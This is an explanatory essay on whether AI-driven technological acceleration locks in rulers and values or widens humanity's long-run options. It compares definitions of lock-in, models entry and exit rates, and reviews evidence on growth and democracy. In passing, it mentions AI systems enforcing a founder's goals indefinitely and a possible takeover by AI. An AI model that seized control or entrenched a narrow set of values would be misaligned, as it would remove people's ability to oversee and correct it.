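# Does faster technological progress close off humanity's long-run options or widen them?

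## What lock-in means and how faster technology could affect it

Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale choices shape the long-term future. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field. He also founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where macrostrategy was a core subject. The field is still tiny, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses in *Macrostrategy research* that only dozens of people do dedicated work on the parts relevant to AI.

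One dispute about lock-in is whether faster technological progress, especially progress driven by AI, might fix today's rulers, values and institutions in place or give later generations more futures to choose from. The strongest argument for entrenchment is that whoever holds power when the most powerful tools arrive could use them to prevent everything that has ended regimes in the past, from the ruler's death to mutiny in the army, before anyone has had time to work out what is worth keeping. The argument for wider freedom is that new technology has always been one of the main threats to established rulers and belief systems, so slowing it down protects whoever is in power today and leaves everyone else poorer and less able to object.

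Both sides can agree that the near future will be turbulent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. They expect enormous change while it lasts, and they think regimes could use it to entrench themselves and then survive for an extremely long time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but still ends with the ball in a single slot.

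In this dispute, acceleration means reaching a given level of technology sooner than otherwise. The level that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

Acceleration does not by itself lock anything in. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, distinguishes speed-ups from what he calls persistent differences. A speed-up moves a society further along a trend than it would otherwise have been at each later date. A persistent difference puts the world into a lasting state when a different state would otherwise have lasted. If humanity reached every milestone ten years early and nothing else changed, its long-run options would be almost the same. They would be slightly wider,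 because as the universe expands, galaxies drift out of reach of any spacecraft. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the loss from delay at about one part in five billion a year and does not think it justifies haste. The dispute is therefore about whether the pace of progress changes where humanity ends up, as well as when it gets there.

### Personal freedom and long-run options

A second disagreement can go unnoticed because "freedom" can mean either personal freedom or long-run options. Personal freedom is what individuals alive at a given time are able and allowed to do. Long-run options are the important futures that still have a real chance of happening and that later people could choose to bring about. A new technology can increase one while reducing the other.

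MacAskill describes a case in which people might have more day-to-day freedom than most people alive now, even though their civilisation's possible futures have shrunk to whatever a dictator happens to like. After AGI, the dictator designs the minds of the next generation to endorse the regime. Nobody would ever rebel, so the dictator would not need to watch or punish anybody. The citizens could be rich and healthy, and could travel and publish as they pleased.

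A less exotic form of lock-in is a prosperous world whose constitution nobody can amend, which would not require designed minds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that wealth could make such an arrangement easier to accept. Once everyone can live in extreme comfort, people would barely notice if some of the surplus were spent on stability. They might then accept the loss of long-run options partly because their personal freedom had grown.

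Restricting what people can do now can also keep long-run options open. A permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation would remove an option from individuals or states but keep nearly every other future available. Farming may be a historical example. It brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, as Finnveden and colleagues note, yet cities, writing and science all came out of farming societies. How a technology affected its first users' wealth or freedom is therefore weak evidence about which futures it left open.

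### Where the word comes from

The term "lock-in" is widely used in large part because of economist W. Brian Arthur's model of how markets choose between rival technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur showed that random events can commit an economy to a technology that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to dislodge it. Scott Page's commentary on the article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports more than 13,000 citations to it. According to Page, Arthur showed that economists' usual assumption that markets pick the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

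Arthur had set out the model by 1983, in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of buyers. Half the buyers, the R-type, initially prefer A, and the other half, the S-type, initially prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys once and keeps the purchase. An R-buyer gets a payoff of *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r*·*n*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r*·*n*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier buyers of each. An S-buyer gets *a*<sub>S</sub> + *s*·*n*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b*<sub>S</sub> + *s*·*n*<sub>B</sub> from B. The *a* and *b* terms are the buyers' initial preferences. The *r* and *s* terms measure how much each earlier purchase adds to the payoff, for instance because engineers learn from machines in use and build better ones.

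Buyers' choices depend on their tastes and on A's lead, *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>. While the lead is small, buyers follow their tastes, and each purchase moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. If *r* and *s* are positive, a big enough lead outweighs taste. Once A is ahead by more than (*b*<sub>S</sub> − *a*<sub>S</sub>)/*s*, S-buyers also choose A, so its lead can only grow. Once B is ahead by more than (*a*<sub>R</sub> − *b*<sub>R</sub>)/*r*, everyone chooses B. Mathematicians call these thresholds absorbing barriers, and the lead is certain to reach one of them eventually.

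Suppose A needs a lead of six to win over the S-buyers, and B needs a lead of only four to win over the R-buyers. A then has a 40% chance of taking the whole market and B has a 60% chance, and the contest ends after an average of 24 purchases. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes could calculate these odds but could not predict the winner, because that depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. The winner also may not be the technology that would have served buyers better after years of development.

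Lock-in comes from increasing returns, which make a technology more valuable as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, a survey on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more valuable to the next railway as more connecting lines use it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the good dam sites, and in Arthur's model technologies of that kind end up sharing the market. Arthur's own examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard and a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands ran anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. The keyboard is a shaky example because economists dispute whether QWERTY is an inferior layout. In laboratory experiments that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published in 2009, no group of buyers stayed stuck with a worse product.

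Lock-in, in Arthur's sense, can last a long time without being permanent. Steam, electricity and petrol competed to power the first cars, and Arthur dates petrol's decisive edge in North America to between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. That small lead lasted a century. Electric cars are now regaining part of the market because batteries improved. Further invention weakened the lock-in, and people who expect faster progress to widen humanity's options would predict roughly the same for governments and creeds.

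### Four definitions and three hard cases

Macrostrategists borrowed the word for something larger and have not settled on one meaning. Ord, as quoted by Finnveden and colleagues, uses it to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's entry on *Value lock-in* similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered. Ord uses the idea to explain existential catastrophe, in which humanity loses its potential by getting locked into a bad set of futures. These might be extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

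In *Value lock-in notes*, the physicist Jess Riedel (2021) describes lock-in using the idea of a "singleton", a term Bostrom coined for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If that agency is an AGI whose values do not change over time, Riedel considers those values locked in. The lock-in is global if the agency's reach extends to all life that began on Earth.

Two years later Riedel, with Finnveden and Shulman, gave a broader definition that doesn't mention AI or a single ruler. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial chance. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has seen the course of millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats the weather and the genes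 of future people as random. Value lock-in applies the same idea to values. Before the event, many different values might have come to guide powerful actors, and after it, values from outside a narrow set are very unlikely ever to do so.

MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. He prefers "persistent path dependence", meaning an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good the future is expected to be. His example is a contest between the United States and China to become the world's dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI. Who won could matter for the value of the future even if the winner's system of government changed beyond recognition over the following centuries.

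The definitions give different verdicts on awkward cases.

| Definition | Human extinction | A dictator who could relent but never will | A society that has reflected at length and settled its views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: almost impossible to change | Lock-in | Not lock-in, if the dictator's own power to change course counts | Not lock-in while the society can still change its mind |
| Riedel: one top AI decision-maker with stable values | Not lock-in, unless such an AI outlives humanity | Lock-in only if the dictator rules through such an AI | Lock-in only if the society hands its values to such an AI |
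| Finnveden and colleagues: a sharp fall in uncertainty | Lock-in | Lock-in | Lock-in, if the result was in real doubt beforehand |
| MacAskill: persistent path dependence | Lock-in, if the expected value of the future changes | Lock-in, on the same condition | Lock-in only if a different history would have led to different values |

Extinction is a complicated case of lock-in because it is permanent for humanity but need not be permanent for civilisation. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if all life here ended, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. Extinction would then mostly determine who occupies the region, and calling it a loss would require believing that the replacements would not do much better. These are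 one philosopher's guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, but the distinction between humanity and civilisation does not depend on them.

Ord's wording is hard to apply to the dictator. The subjects cannot change anything, but the ruler could change everything tomorrow, so whether change is "almost impossible" depends on whose abilities one has in mind. Finnveden and colleagues rejected the wording for this reason. It is even harder to apply if someone builds the rulers, or AI systems, to dislike certain changes, because it is then unclear whether they "can" make those changes. MacAskill considers people who could alter society but never will to be among the central cases that "lock-in" ought to cover. A definition based on probability easily covers them, because other futures are very unlikely if the dictator is very unlikely to relent.

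That strength is a weakness when the definition is applied to the reflective society. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the considered view of people who remain open to argument but are unlikely to hear a new one. Uncertainty has fallen in both cases. Ord's wording does distinguish them, since the reflective society can still change course. MacAskill's condition about history separates them in another way. The values a society reaches through reflection are path-dependent if they depend on who did the thinking or what those people believed at the start, however careful they were, but not if almost any society that thought for long enough would reach the same values.

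Lock-in also does not require anyone in charge. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups sending waves of space settlers in different directions, after which worldwide coordination becomes permanently infeasible. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky describes a grimmer possibility, in which military competition between advanced societies goes on forever and the beings that populate the galaxy do little except strive for resources. Nobody would have chosen that world, but it would be predictable from early on and most of the alternatives would be gone.

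Of the four definitions, the one based on uncertainty is the most useful for a dispute about speed, because it covers dictators, committees and blind competition alike and leaves open whether the result is good or bad. From here on, "lock-in" means an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely for some important feature of the world. "Entrenchment" is broader and means making a ruler, group or rule harder to remove for any length of time. There is no sharp border between the two, because nobody has fixed how large a fall in uncertainty has to be to count as lock-in, and the definition relies on an all-seeing observer who does not exist. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third in total this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. He does not derive this figure from a model, so it is best read as a sign of how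 seriously he takes the subject.

### Why some lock-in may be good

Some options are not worth keeping. A lasting ban on slavery and torture would rule out many possible futures, but few people would want those futures. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but accepts that locking in protections for human rights could be good. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may even be necessary. If a bad creed could become permanent, a society that refuses to lock anything in stays vulnerable to that creed for as long as the society exists.

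However, every group can reason this way. MacAskill notes that declining to lock in one's values can look reckless because fascists might take over later, but that a fascist would have the same worry about liberals and communists. Past societies were often confident in values that now look monstrous. If a slaveholding society had been able to write its property laws into a permanent constitution, its leaders would probably have thought they were protecting a basic right.

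Finnveden and colleagues suggest one solution, an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would make the procedure for changing decisions permanent. A lasting rule against banning criticism would be one example, and the measures Karnofsky imagines for keeping a world dynamic, by deliberately enforcing some diversity and even randomness, would be another. Locking in only a procedure is appealing, but it is not fully distinct from locking in an outcome. Somebody has to decide who votes and what counts as reflection, and a mistake about either would last as long as the procedure. Finnveden and colleagues also note that both kinds of institution may need much the same capabilities. For example, a government able to guarantee free elections for a million years would have most of what it needs to abolish them for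 as long.

Basic rights still seem better suited to being permanent than most things, because they limit what the powerful can do to people who disagree with them. A permanent rule that keeps dissenters alive and able to speak preserves more options for later generations than it removes, unlike a permanent religion, economic system or ruling family.

### Entry and exit rates

Suppose a society is always either open or locked in. The entry rate is the yearly chance that an open society becomes locked in, and the exit rate is the yearly chance that a locked-in society opens again. Tarsney similarly calls a state of the world persistent if the chance of leaving it, per unit of time, is low.

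With a constant exit rate, the average length of a lock-in is one divided by the rate. A 1% yearly chance of exit gives an average of about 100 years, and 0.01% gives about 10,000. Individual lock-ins would vary widely around the average. At 1% a year, half would end within 69 years, more than a third would outlast a century, and about one in 23,000 would last a thousand years. Macrostrategy deals with spans of millions of years, and on that scale a 1% exit rate describes entrenchment and hardly counts as lock-in, since permanence requires a rate very close to zero.

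Now suppose that lock-in has no exit. If the entry rate is 0.1% a year, the chance that a society is still open is about 37% after 1,000 years (0.999^1,000) and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Any constant entry rate, however small, makes lock-in nearly certain given enough time. Karnofsky points out that societies opposed to lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a few years under a government that favours it could be enough to make it permanent.

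When the entry and exit rates are both above zero, a society moves in and out of lock-in. Over the long run, the share of time it spends locked in equals the entry rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With entry at 0.1% and exit at 1%, that share is 9%. If the exit rate falls to 0.01% and the entry rate stays the same, the share rises to 91%. Technology that makes tyrants harder to remove could therefore leave a society locked in most of the time, even if it doesn't help them gain power.

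The sum of the two rates also determines how long today's choices matter. With entry at 0.1% and exit at 0.01%, a society that starts open is 33 percentage points more likely to be open 1,000 years later than one that starts locked in. After 10,000 years, the starting point makes practically no difference. This supports a common objection to macrostrategy, that the effects of present actions fade over time. The objection fails only if both the open and locked-in states are long-lasting. Preventing a lock-in achieves little in the long run if the same lock-in would happen a century later anyway.

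The near certainty of eventual lock-in depends on assuming constant rates, but real rates may change. If an entry rate of 0.1% a year halved every century, the chance of ever becoming locked in would be only about 13%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if dangerous stable states are within reach today and later become very unlikely for good, something must have stabilised the world against them. On their view, a permanently falling entry rate is itself a mild lock-in, presumably a good one. Exit rates can also change, and may fall during a lock-in if each period in power lets a group secure a longer one.

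Past regimes have tended not to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies overran it. Finnveden and colleagues list the causes of such endings as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. It is uncertain how much the deaths of leaders contribute. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. Both could be right if most dictators fall to rivals long before old age, while the regimes that outlast their founders change when a successor takes over.

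Acceleration might raise or lower the entry rate in several ways:

- The first country or company to reach a powerful technology may gain a lead that no rival can close.
- Governments may introduce mass surveillance to contain new weapons and then keep it.
- Institutions may have less time to deliberate before a choice becomes permanent.
- Opinions may converge if most people think with the help of a few similar AI systems.
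- Rising incomes may strengthen citizens who want a say in how they are governed.
- Humanity may spend fewer years in the period when lock-in is easiest.

It might also change the exit rate:

- Machines may replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal has brought regimes down.
- Medicine may extend rulers' lives and make successions rare.
- AI systems may go on enforcing a founder's goals after the founder is gone.
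- New inventions may upset a settled balance of power or give dissidents better ways to organise.
- The visible success of open societies abroad may cost a closed regime the loyalty of its own supporters.
- Society may sooner reach technological maturity, the hypothetical state in which nearly every possible major technology has been invented, and so run out of inventions that disturb the existing order.

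## Growth and political freedom: South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China

The most familiar argument that faster progress opens societies up is that new technology makes people richer, and richer people tend to have more education, more time and less reason to obey whoever they depend on for a living. Writers who argue this way often treat three separate claims as one: that growth increases personal freedom, that it brings or protects democracy, and that it keeps long-run options open. The first could be true even if the other two were false.

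The best-known version of the claim about personal freedom is in *Development as Freedom* (1999), by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. He defines development as the expansion of what people are able to do and be, such as surviving childhood, learning to read, choosing a job or speaking in public without fear. Income helps people gain many of these abilities but does not guarantee them. Sen notes that African American men were less likely to reach old age than men in China or the Indian state of Kerala, who were far poorer. He also counts political rights as part of development, and he rejects the view, associated with Singapore's first prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, that poor countries need authoritarian government to grow.

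The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising incomes make societies more tolerant and democratic. People judge how well they are doing partly by comparing themselves with their neighbours and partly by comparing their lives now with their lives in the past. Most people cannot be better off than their neighbours, but in a growing economy most can be better off than they used to be. Friedman thinks they then mind less when immigrants or minorities catch up, and that they become more hostile when incomes stagnate. He concedes that the Great Depression is an exception, because it made American politics more generous. On his theory the rate of growth matters more than the level of income, so even a very rich country could become less tolerant if most of its people stopped getting richer.

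Jason Crawford, in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, argues more directly from technology. Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, thinks science and industry are good because they ultimately help people flourish. His central idea is agency, the ability to choose one's own destiny instead of being at the mercy of nature. In *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control*, a Foresight Institute podcast about the book, he suggests that humanity should aim to control the climate, with a sort of thermostat for the Earth, rather than just stop it from changing.

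The economist Tyler Cowen sees growth as close to a moral duty because it compounds. After a century, an economy growing at 1% a year is 2.7 times as large, and one growing at 2% is 7.2 times as large. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that the welfare of people in the distant future should count about as much as that of people alive now, so societies should give priority to the highest growth rate they can sustain while respecting basic human rights. He includes leisure and the environment in his measure of wealth.

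Crawford and Cowen come closest to a claim about long-run options, but neither quite establishes it. A thermostat for the Earth would give humanity more control over nature, but somebody would have to set the temperature, and everyone else would have to live with it. Growth also cannot keep compounding on the timescales relevant to macrostrategy. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would multiply by about 10<sup>86</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reaching the eventual plateau early would only be a speed-up in Tarsney's sense. For growth to widen long-run options, it probably has to affect who holds power and how easily other people can replace them, so the claim about democracy matters most here.

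### Two countries that became democracies and two that did not

In May 1961, Major General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, put the country's income per head that year at $911, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Park governed until his own intelligence chief shot him in 1979. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, then took power, and his troops killed protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980. By 1987 income per head had reached $5,080. That June, huge crowds of students, workers and office employees forced Chun's government to accept direct presidential elections. His ally Roh Tae-woo won the first election because the opposition split its vote, but an opposition leader, Kim Dae-jung, won ten years later. South Korea has remained a democracy since. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December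 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and the constitutional court later removed him from office.

Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, imposed martial law in 1949. Income per head rose from $968 in 1952 to $8,067 in 1990. Dissidents founded an illegal opposition party in 1986, and President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated it. He lifted martial law in 1987 and died six months later. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, and the opposition won the presidency in 2000.

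Singapore started out richer than South Korea or Taiwan, with $1,845 per head at independence in 1965, and reached $11,698 in 1990. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, winning every general election. Opposition parties can compete and sometimes win seats, but for decades the party's leaders sued their critics for defamation and tightly controlled the press. In *Economic Development and Democracy*, a review of sixty years of research, Treisman (2020) calls Singapore the one exception that is hard to explain.

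The Chinese Communist Party has ruled mainland China since 1949. It began market reforms in 1978, sent the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. Growth has still transformed ordinary life. In the 1970s the state assigned most city jobs and tied farmers to communes, but people can now choose a career, move to a city, start a company or take a holiday abroad. Personal freedom has not increased in every respect. The government limited most urban couples to one child for over three decades of rapid growth, and it now watches the public with tools such as facial recognition.

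China may still be too poor to count as an exception. Treisman points out that only developed democracies, a few dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore have ever had incomes above about $25,000 per head, in 2011 dollars. China's was below $15,000 in 2016, a level at which autocracy is common. A country that starts at $15,000 and grows at 5% a year, roughly China's recent pace, takes ten and a half years to reach $25,000, so China is only now approaching the income at which its autocracy would be unusual.

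All four countries support the claim that growth widens personal freedom, at least in material terms, but they provide much less evidence about democracy. South Korea and Taiwan both relied on American protection, and Przeworski and Limongi suspect that Taiwan opened up for geopolitical reasons. They also point out that if Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2% risk of ending every year from 1961, for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about an even chance of ending by 1995, and people would probably have mistakenly credited the economy.

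### How regimes change as incomes rise

One way around this problem is to study many countries at once, as the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset did in 1959 in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*. He compared groups of countries in Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America, and found that the more democratic ones were on average richer, more industrial, more urban and better educated. His article became the foundation of modernisation theory, according to which these changes happen together and make democracy more likely.

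Lipset's pattern could arise in two ways. Dictatorships might turn into democracies as they get richer. Or democracies might appear at any income level but survive only in rich countries, so that rich democracies accumulate. To distinguish between these explanations, Przeworski and Limongi classified the governments of 135 countries in each year from 1950 to 1990. They counted a country as a democracy if it filled its top offices through elections that the opposition had some chance of winning, and they left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. Then they counted how often each kind of regime ended at each level of income.

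| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Yearly chance that a dictatorship ends | Yearly chance that a democracy ends | Eventual share of democracies at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 30% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 88% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 88% |
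| Above 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% |

The last column applies the arithmetic of entry and exit rates to the two yearly chances, on the assumption that they never change.

A democracy with a per capita income below $1,000 had an expected lifespan of eight years. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina in 1975, at $6,055. Above that income, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years, including 252 years of economic crisis, and none collapsed. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in a rich country have less to gain from seizing everything and more to lose from a fight.

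Przeworski and Limongi found no comparable threshold at which dictatorships fall. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships developed for long enough to reach $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely to be a democracy as not. Those that became democracies did so at widely varying incomes. Spain passed $4,115 in 1964 and became a democracy in 1976, while Singapore passed it in 1972 and never became one. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that political actors can create democracy at any income and that wealth then preserves it.

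Their own numbers fit modernisation theory better than this conclusion suggests. The yearly chance that a dictatorship ends rises almost tenfold between the poorest countries and those with incomes of $5,001 to $6,000, so its expected life falls from about 150 years to 16. The fall in the rate at higher incomes rests on only three transitions in 62 country-years. Boix and Stokes replied in 2003 with data going back to the mid-nineteenth century, in which development did predict transitions to democracy. Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2005), in *Democratic Transitions*, also found support for modernisation theory once they treated partial democracies as a separate category.

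Przeworski and Limongi's better evidence comes from comparing old and new states. In countries that gained independence after 1950, dictatorships with incomes above $2,000 lasted a combined 185 years, and only one of them fell. In older countries, 24 such dictatorships fell in a combined 563 years. If growth undermined dictatorships, it did so mainly in countries that had long been independent.

### Comparing each country with its own past

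Rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides income, and some of those differences may explain both wealth and democracy. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but that does not show that Colombia would become more democratic if it got richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, dealt with this by using country fixed effects, a statistical method that in effect compares each country with its own past. They estimated the equation

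*d*<sub>i,t</sub> = α·*d*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γ·*y*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + μ<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub> + *u*<sub>i,t</sub>

where *d* is the democracy score of country *i* in period *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is the logarithm of income per head. The term μ absorbs worldwide changes in each period, and *u* is whatever remains unexplained. The fixed effect δ absorbs everything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial history. The number of interest is γ, the effect of income.

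Acemoglu and colleagues had 945 observations of 150 countries, taken every five years from 1960 to 2000. Without the fixed effects, γ was 0.072, so a country with 10% more income would score about 0.007 higher five years later. With them, γ fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. That is indistinguishable from zero, though the margin of error still just includes 0.072. The drop was clearer when they left out past democracy scores, from 0.233 to 0.054 with a standard error of 0.046. They also looked at changes in income that came from growth in a country's trading partners, which domestic politics could hardly have caused, and again found no sign that income promotes democracy. They found the same in a separate set of 25 countries from 1875 to 2000.

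The link between growth and democracy reappears over five centuries. Across 135 countries, those whose incomes grew more between 1500 and 2000 also tended to become more democratic, with a coefficient of 0.134. Much of this link disappears after adjusting for religion, date of independence and early limits on rulers' power. Among former colonies, no statistically significant link remains after adjusting for those limits, date of independence and population density in 1500. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that countries set off on different paths at a few critical junctures. In the Andes, for example, colonisers built an economy on the forced labour of a large indigenous population, which suited neither industry nor elections. In the north-eastern United States, settlers with small farms wanted representation and were free to start businesses. If they are right, wealth and democracy have a common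 cause centuries back, and its lasting effect is an example of path dependence.

Their companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), looked separately at transitions to and from democracy and found no effect of income on either. This result contradicts even the part of modernisation theory that Przeworski and Limongi accepted.

Several economists and political scientists have criticized the method. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that this use of fixed effects was bound to make income look unimportant. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, allowed the effect of income to differ between groups of countries, and found that higher income went with less democracy in former colonies and more elsewhere. An average of the two effects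 would be near zero even though income mattered in both groups.

Treisman's reply is the most useful for a question about speed because he measured the effect of income over different periods. He kept the fixed effects but extended the data back to 1820. A tenfold rise in income made an autocracy only about 1.5 percentage points more likely to introduce at least minimally competitive elections within a year, but 37 points more likely within ten years and 69 within twenty. The effect on becoming a full liberal democracy was much smaller and less certain, at 23 points after twenty years.

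Treisman explains the delay by arguing that wealth prepares a country for democracy but something else has to trigger the change, usually a ruler's departure. South Korea fits this explanation well. When Park died in 1979, income was still below Przeworski and Limongi's $4,115 threshold, and another general replaced him. When Chun's term was ending eight years later, income was above the threshold, and the dictatorship gave way to democracy. Spain's transition came only after Franco died. Singapore fits badly, because it has changed prime ministers three times since 1990, at very high incomes, and the same party still governs. If Treisman is right, the removal of China's term limits in 2018 affected more than Xi Jinping's own career, because it made opportunities for political change less frequent.

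The newest reply, *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that growth weakens democracy at first and strengthens it later. It proposes that when wages rise in a poor country, people give up political activism to work longer hours, whereas people who already have plenty would rather spend time on politics. In data on 151 countries from 1960 to 2010, each extra $1,000 of income per head lowered a country's democracy score by 0.83 points out of 100 when income was below $40,000 per head (in 2017 dollars), and raised the score by 0.10 points when income was above that level.

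This result is fragile. Debowicz and colleagues picked the turning point by seeing which values fitted the data. A turning point of $35,000 gives no significant result, and with a different measure of democracy the pattern appears at $50,000 and $70,000 but not at $40,000. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies when they were far poorer than $40,000 a head. Still, it is plausible that people busy getting richer may put off politics, and this describes urban China in the 1990s quite well.

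Growth probably makes dictatorships more likely to become democracies over a couple of decades, on average, but the evidence does not justify confidence that it will do so in any particular country within a few years. There is somewhat better evidence that wealth protects existing democracies. Some of the association also arises because democracy raises growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2014) estimates that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run, after controlling for country fixed effects and the economy's earlier path. This undercuts the idea that poor countries must choose between freedom and growth. The gain is modest, though, compared with the more than fivefold increase that South Korea achieved under military rule.

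### Democratic decline in rich countries

The decline of democracy over the last few years is hard to explain if wealth protects democracy. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the level of democracy that the average person in the world experiences is back to where it was in 1978. In Western Europe and North America it is at its lowest for over fifty years, mainly because of the United States, which the institute no longer classifies as a liberal democracy. V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, compiles its scores from the judgements of about 4,200 experts, according to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026).

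At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that only 7% of people lived in liberal democracies and that freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries during 2025. Six of the ten countries that had newly begun to move towards autocracy are in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom, according to the V-Dem Institute.

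The comparison with 1978 makes things look worse than a count of countries would. V-Dem's average weights countries by population, so changes in a few large ones, such as India and the United States, move it a lot. Przeworski and Limongi counted only 42 democracies in 1978, about half of V-Dem's present total, although the two definitions differ. Przeworski and Limongi would still call a country a democracy if it stopped being a liberal one but held elections that the government might lose, so V-Dem's scores can fall without any rich democracy collapsing in their sense.

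But their rule may have missed the kind of decline V-Dem is recording. They treated a coup as the sign that a democracy had ended, but elected leaders in Venezuela and Turkey later weakened courts, newspapers and rival parties over many years without one. Wealth may do more to deter coups by generals than to deter elected politicians from weakening democracy in this way. The United States is also hard for Friedman's theory to explain, because it has grown faster than most of Western Europe over the past decade. He could answer that national growth is irrelevant if most people don't feel it, which is a fair reading of his theory but makes it harder to test.

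### Longer periods and faster growth

Forty years without a collapse is weak evidence that rich democracies will last for centuries. If each had a 0.4% chance of collapsing each year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no collapse in 736 country-years. At that rate, half would fall within about 173 years, and fewer than one in fifty would last a thousand. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of those country-years come from a small group of allies that lived through the same Cold War under American protection. Przeworski and Limongi's remark that democracies above $6,055 could expect to last forever goes well beyond what they observed.

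The same caution applies to dictatorships, where it favours the optimists. In countries with incomes above $5,000, about 5.7% of dictatorships ended each year, so the average one lasted less than two decades, which is entrenchment but far from lock-in. The regimes in these studies had rulers who grew old, governed with twentieth-century tools, and existed in a world where other countries were free to compete with them.

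Only the five-century evidence covers a long enough period, and it is mixed. If colonial institutions still affect who is rich and free, then decisions made at one critical juncture can have effects for centuries, and a fast technological transition might be another such juncture. However, Treisman calculates that European settler mortality, a common proxy for how harshly Europeans ruled their colonies, explains less than a tenth of the variation in democracy among former colonies today. Panama and Indonesia had some of the worst conditions for settlers, yet both have been democratic for decades. Colonial rule affected these countries but did not permanently determine their political systems.

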